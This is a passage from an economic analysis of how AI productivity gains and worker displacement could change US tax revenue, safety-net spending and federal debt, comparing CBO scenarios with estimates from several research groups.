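CBO had to make that guess with information that soon became dated. CBO (2026) completed its economic projections on December 3, 2025, a few weeks after Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*. The index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

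Anyone making the forecast today would have good reason to start from a higher figure than CBO did. The index rose sixteenfold in a year, and greater capability affects both parts of the shortcut, since a more capable system can take on more tasks and needs less correction on each. That doesn't imply a sixteenfold rise in the productivity gain, because the index measures what AI can do on well-defined projects, and much paid work doesn't come in that form.

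Productivity statistics give less support for a change. Federal Reserve Board staff economists conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. Productivity has picked up recently, but they think the likely causes predate the spread of generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though adoption is growing fast. They did most of this analysis by June 2026 and looked at effects that had already shown up in the data, so it gives good reason to doubt a large gain in 2026 but much less reason to doubt one in 2032.

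Higher interest rates have also made the investment part of the gain less certain. CBO assumed that the interest rate on ten-year Treasury notes would average 4.1 percent in 2026. By September 24 it was 5.2 percent, according to the Senate Budget Committee, whose senior Democrat blamed inflation from tariffs and the war in Iran. If borrowing stays that expensive, companies may buy less new equipment, and output could rise by less than 1 percent even if AI adds as much to TFP as CBO assumed.

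Part of the disagreement may come from CBO's practice of forecasting the middle outcome, or median. If AI had a 90 percent chance of adding 0.1 point a year and a 10 percent chance of adding a full point, the median would be 0.1, but the average, weighted by probability, would be 0.19. A forecaster could therefore take the larger effect seriously and still publish 0.1.

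## Estimates of the effects on taxes and safety-net programs

AI's effects on jobs and pay reach the federal budget through the individual income tax, the payroll tax, taxes on profits, and spending on benefits. The Congressional Budget Office surveyed channels like these in December 2024. AI may reduce revenue at first because, as Gaudette and Moller point out, businesses can deduct what they spend on it, which may lower their taxable income before the investment pays off.

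CBO projected in February 2026 how much each tax would bring in, as a percentage of GDP:

| Source of revenue | 2025 (actual) | 2026 | 2027 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Payroll tax | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Corporate income tax | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Customs duties | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Other | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total | 17.2 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

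Individual income and payroll taxes make up 82 percent of revenue in 2026, and the corporate tax only 7 percent. The 82 percent includes individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of many small businesses, so not all of it comes from work.

Dividing these receipts by the wages and profits in the same forecast gives a payroll tax of about 14 cents per dollar of wages and a corporate tax of about 11 cents per dollar of domestic corporate profit. The corporate figure is below the legal rate of 21 percent partly because many smaller corporations pass their profits to owners, who pay individual income tax on them, and partly because companies can write off new equipment quickly.

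### When $100 of pay becomes profit

Suppose the support office spends $100 less on an agent and its profit rises by $100. The change in revenue is

income shifted × (tax rate on profit − tax rate on pay)

Both rates depend on who receives the money. In the table below, the $100 of pay includes the employer's half of the payroll tax. The employer and the worker each pay 7.65 percent of wages up to a cap of $184,500 in 2026. Above the cap, the employer pays 1.45 percent and a high earner pays 2.35 percent. The agent's last dollar of wages falls in the 12 percent income tax bracket, and an executive's falls in the top bracket of 37 percent. The corporate rate is 21 percent, and the top rate on dividends and long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent. The figures exclude state taxes.

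| Who receives the $100 | Payroll tax | Corporate tax | Individual income tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | $14.21 | – | $11.15 | $25.36 |
| Executive | $3.75 | – | $36.47 | $40.22 |
| Company, which retains the profit | – | $21.00 | – | $21.00 |
| Shareholder taxed at the top rate | – | $21.00 | $18.80 | $39.80 |
| Tax-exempt shareholder, such as a charity's endowment | – | $21.00 | – | $21.00 |

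If the agent's $100 becomes profit that the company retains, the government loses $4.36. If the company pays the profit to a wealthy shareholder instead, the government gains $14.44. Replacing an executive almost always reduces revenue, most of all when the profit goes to an endowment or stays in the company. Revenue can also rise when the worker is poor, because someone who owes no income tax pays only the $14.21 in payroll tax. Employer-paid health insurance is exempt from both taxes, so when a company saves $100 on premiums, revenue rises from zero to at least $21.

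The table probably overstates the tax on profit. A company that spends the $100 on chips and deducts the full cost owes nothing on it that year. Retained profit raises the share price, but shareholders owe tax on the gain only when they sell. If they die first, their heirs never owe tax on the gain up to that point. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) notes that retirement accounts and endowments hold much of the country's capital. After allowing for most of these factors, Dynan and colleagues assume a 15 percent tax rate on the capital income AI would generate for the richest fifth of households.

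The researchers calculate their 15 percent tax rate in steps. CBO estimates that new investments that just cover their cost of funding are taxed at about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for structures, and the researchers use 10 percent as a rough average. Existing assets and unusually high profits are subject to the 21 percent corporate tax and then an effective 9 percent tax on capital gains, for a combined rate of 28 percent (1 − 0.79 × 0.91). Weighting the 10 and 28 percent rates equally gives 19 percent, and an allowance for evasion lowers that to 15 percent. The equal weighting is a guess. If AI mostly produces very high profits for a few companies, the true rate would be closer to 28 percent.

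### Benefits for people who lose work

Unemployment insurance responds first. Rules differ between states, but a laid-off worker generally receives about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. A support agent who earned $40,000 a year would get about $10,000 in total. The graduate whom the office never hired would usually get nothing, because she has no earnings record. If AI continues to reduce hiring more than it increases layoffs, the program will replace little of the lost income.

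Eligibility for food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes, depends on household income, so she could qualify for those programs too. An agent who loses employer health insurance along with the job may turn to Medicaid. But starting in 2027, the 2025 tax and spending law will require many adults to work, train or volunteer 80 hours a month to stay on Medicaid, and a person who has lost a job to AI might not manage that.

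Social Security spending responds slowly and mostly moves in the same direction as wages. The program ties a new retiree's first benefit to wages, so if AI raises pay, it eventually raises benefits. After that first benefit, a retiree's payments rise only with prices. If AI's gains go to profits instead, neither benefits nor the payroll tax revenue that funds them grows as a result. Workers who spend years without a job earn fewer credits and receive smaller benefits, which reduces government spending.

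### What CBO's growth scenarios include

CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy* (2025) contains six economic and two budgetary variations on the agency's 30-year projection. Dynan and colleagues explain that when total factor productivity (TFP) grows faster in these scenarios, revenue rises slightly more than GDP. Many tax thresholds rise only with inflation and some not at all, so growing incomes push people into higher rates. An extra half a percentage point of TFP growth a year adds 0.14 percent of GDP to revenue after three decades, on top of the revenue gained from having a larger economy.

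CBO does include the Social Security response. It also assumes that growth lowers poverty, so fewer people qualify for Medicaid. It holds Medicare and Medicaid spending per person unchanged for ten years and then lets it grow with the economy. In its estimates, growth has no effect on SNAP, subsidies for Affordable Care Act marketplace insurance, or defense and other spending that Congress sets each year.

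Holding SNAP fixed probably overstates spending a little if growth makes everyone richer, but it would understate spending if the growth came with mass layoffs.

CBO also publishes a workbook that anyone can use to build shorter-term scenarios. The 2025 version lets users change productivity growth, labor force growth, interest rates and inflation. A user could model people leaving the labor force by lowering labor force growth, but could not shift income from pay to profits, because the workbook has no setting for labor's share of income.

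Changes in growth within the range that CBO tests have modest effects on deficits over ten years. The 2024 edition of CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* included a scenario in which productivity grew 0.1 percentage point a year more slowly, a difference about the size of the AI gain now in the baseline. The scenario with the largest effect, of the four in that edition, added $324 billion to ten-year deficits of $20.0 trillion, so losing an AI gain of that size would have raised deficits by less than 2 percent. In the April 2026 edition, four adverse scenarios each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits of $24.4 trillion.

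### Why faster growth lowers the debt

Outside researchers have used CBO's results to study much larger effects. Dynan and colleagues apply the 2025 scenarios to CBO's latest long-term projection, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They assume that Congress makes no policy changes.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fewer people working | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, relative to the projection |
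|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 point | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | −39 points of GDP |
| 2 | 0.5 point | None | Top fifth, from both work and capital | +16% | −49 points |
| 3 | 0.5 point | 2% | Top fifth, from both work and capital | +16% | −49 points |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | +35% | −49 points |
| Variant of 4 | 1 point | 6% | Top fifth, from both work and capital | +35% | −94 points |

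Spending that grows more slowly than GDP accounts for 30 of the 39 points of improvement in the first scenario. For example, the spending that Congress sets each year falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent by 2056. Another 7 points come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a bigger economy even after higher interest rates offset some of the gain. The remaining 2 points come from revenue, which grows only slightly faster than GDP.

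Congress probably would not let that happen. Dynan and colleagues point out that defense spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other annually set spending has shown none for six. If Congress kept to that pattern, much of the improvement would disappear.

Debt falls further in the second scenario because the rich pay higher tax rates. Households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The rich don't owe payroll tax on some of their extra earnings, and fewer poor people earn enough to leave Medicaid, but the extra income tax from the rich more than offsets both effects. Greater inequality can therefore improve the budget if the rich receive much of their extra income as pay.

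The third scenario puts about 3 million more people out of work at any given time, yet the debt is the same as in the second because the researchers assume that longer hours or better skills among the remaining workers make up for the lost labor. They also don't estimate what the jobless would cost in benefits, so the matching debt shouldn't reassure anyone about layoffs.

In the fourth scenario, the economy grows much faster but the budget gains nothing extra, because the new income goes to capital and is taxed at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent. In the variant, where the top fifth also receives some of the gain as pay, debt falls almost twice as much and ends up smaller relative to GDP than it is today.

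### How much of the gain displacement and capital take back

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale reached a similar result over a much shorter period. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows 3.3 percent a year and the labor share falls. Federal revenue in 2030 is $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above CBO's baseline, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). If the labor share instead stays at its 2026 level, the gain is roughly twice as large. Both gains are small next to the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO projects for that year. With slow AI growth, revenue barely changes.

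Both teams therefore find that the benefit to the budget would be about half as large if the gains went to capital. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, since both start from the same tax code and assume a large shift of income to capital. Iselin and Nunn also note that AI could raise revenue by widening pay gaps among workers, or lower it by narrowing them.

An earlier Budget Lab study of worker displacement, from May 2026, assumed productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year, the median expectation in a survey of economists, and compared the results with a baseline in which debt reaches 118 percent of GDP in 2035. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports three outcomes. With full employment, debt stays near its current level, at 100.3 percent. If many people leave the labor force and each receives $5,500 a year, about what the government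 spends per unemployed worker, debt reaches 108 percent. If each receives about $42,000, similar to what it spends per retiree, debt reaches 112 percent.

Displacement with meager aid thus cancels nearly 8 of the 18 points that the productivity boom would have saved, and making the aid almost eight times as generous cancels only 4 more. Most of the damage seems to come from losing the output and taxes that displaced workers would have contributed. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) suggests that stabilizing the debt would require abandoning displaced workers, but the scenario in which debt stabilizes, as Axios describes it, has no mass displacement.

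Accounts of the study's deficit figures conflict. According to Axios, the boom with full employment cuts the 2035 deficit from 6.2 to 3.7 percent of GDP, a 2.5-point improvement. Gaudette and Moller put the improvement at 1.6 points, falling by half to 0.8 after the costs of displacement. Theirs is the only account that gives deficit figures both with and without displacement.

The Budget Lab's aid figures allow a rough estimate of the cost that Dynan and colleagues left out of their third scenario. Supporting 3 million people would cost about $17 billion a year at $5,500 each and $127 billion at $42,400 each, the exact per-person figure in Angelo's account. These totals are between 0.05 and 0.4 percent of GDP in 2026.

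Riedl (2026) assumes much higher costs in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*. Riedl, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, calculates that one extra point of productivity growth a year would raise $834 billion in annual revenue by 2036, and that the costs of displacement would consume 15 to 40 percent of new revenue. Her central estimate of those costs is $250 billion a year. She expects either 2 to 3 million jobless workers or 4 to 5 million young people in worse jobs or out of work, which works out to at least $50,000 per person. That includes benefits, lost taxes and retraining, but it still seems high for a young person who took a lower-paid job, and Riedl doesn't show in the article how she arrived at her estimate.

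Riedl also subtracts $240 billion for higher interest rates, because an AI boom would make businesses compete with the government for loans. In Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, debt after 30 years would be another 12 points lower if interest rates did not rise at all. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a working paper published by Brookings, also counts the costs of longer lives and an AI arms race. It finds that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut annual deficits from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP, but that these costs, together with displacement, higher interest and the shift to capital, could cancel more than half of the improvement.

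### Whether revenue could fall outright

The budget still improves in all of these simulations. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the research organization RAND, reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they assume that AI replaces workers. They examine a hypothetical economy where AI displaces all human labor and a transition where it displaces 10 percent of workers. In each case they vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost.

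With monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profit, and the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double, to about 42 percent, for the government to collect as much as it did from the workers. That rate is close to the executive's $40.22 in the earlier table and far above the agent's $25.36, which fits the researchers' emphasis on well-paid office jobs. If AI mainly replaced support agents, a much smaller increase would be enough.

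When AI is sold at cost, competition lowers prices for customers and leaves little extra profit to tax. Customers could spend the money they save on other things, which would create taxable income elsewhere. Revenue falls most if they don't spend it and total spending in the economy drops. The Federal Reserve would try to prevent that drop, and Price and Suresh recommend stabilizing demand. Even in the mildest case, where displaced workers look for new jobs and find similar pay, Price and Suresh expect revenue losses comparable to those in a recession.

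An invented economy shows how growth and replacement pull against each other. It pays $60 to workers, taxed at 25 percent, and $40 to owners, taxed at 15 percent, so revenue is $21. AI then adds $10 of output, all of it profit, and revenue rises to $22.50. If AI also turns $15 of the old pay into profit, revenue falls back to exactly $21:

$45 × 0.25 + $65 × 0.15 = $21

In the scenario with economic growth, government revenue falls below its starting level once the labor share of income, initially 60 percent, drops below 41 percent. Without growth, any shift of income from pay to profit would reduce revenue.

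### The dispute over the tax base

The effects on the budget therefore depend heavily on how far the labor share falls, and researchers disagree about whether it will fall at all. Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes a first stage in which AI gradually displaces workers and owners of capital receive a growing share of income. In a hypothetical second stage, AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus in data centers and power plants. These companies would report little taxable profit, so they would pay little under the current tax system.

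In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes the adoption of new technology, disputes that AI will shift income from labor to capital. It argues that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did after industrial machinery and computers arrived. It notes that labor's share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, and warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI.

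History supports ITIF's position on the speed of change, but the labor share was 57 percent in 2023, at the bottom of the range ITIF cites. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI will leave people enough tasks that they do better or more cheaply than AI, and evidence from past technologies can't show whether it will.

ITIF also calculates how far the labor share would have to fall to reduce tax revenue. Revenue starts at about $4.7 trillion and would grow to $4.9 trillion in a year if the labor share held steady. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion instead, the share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in that year. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to roughly 21 percent.

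Comparing revenue with its starting level sets a very high bar for finding a loss. Social Security and Medicare costs rise every year, so a government whose revenue stays flat can cover less of them over time. A fairer comparison is with the revenue it would have collected had the labor share stayed the same, and by that standard even a small decline in that share reduces revenue. But ITIF's model leaves out any tax on the extra profit, so it overstates the loss.

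Applying the formula from the $100 example to 1 percent of GDP, about $319 billion in 2026, illustrates both problems. If that much income moved from pay to profit, and labor were taxed at ITIF's 17 percent and the profit at zero, tax revenue would fall by $54 billion a year. If the profit were taxed at 15 percent, as Dynan and colleagues assume, the loss would be $6 billion. If the profit were still taxed at 15 percent but the lost pay had belonged to people in the top fifth, taxed at 25.9 percent, the loss would be $35 billion.
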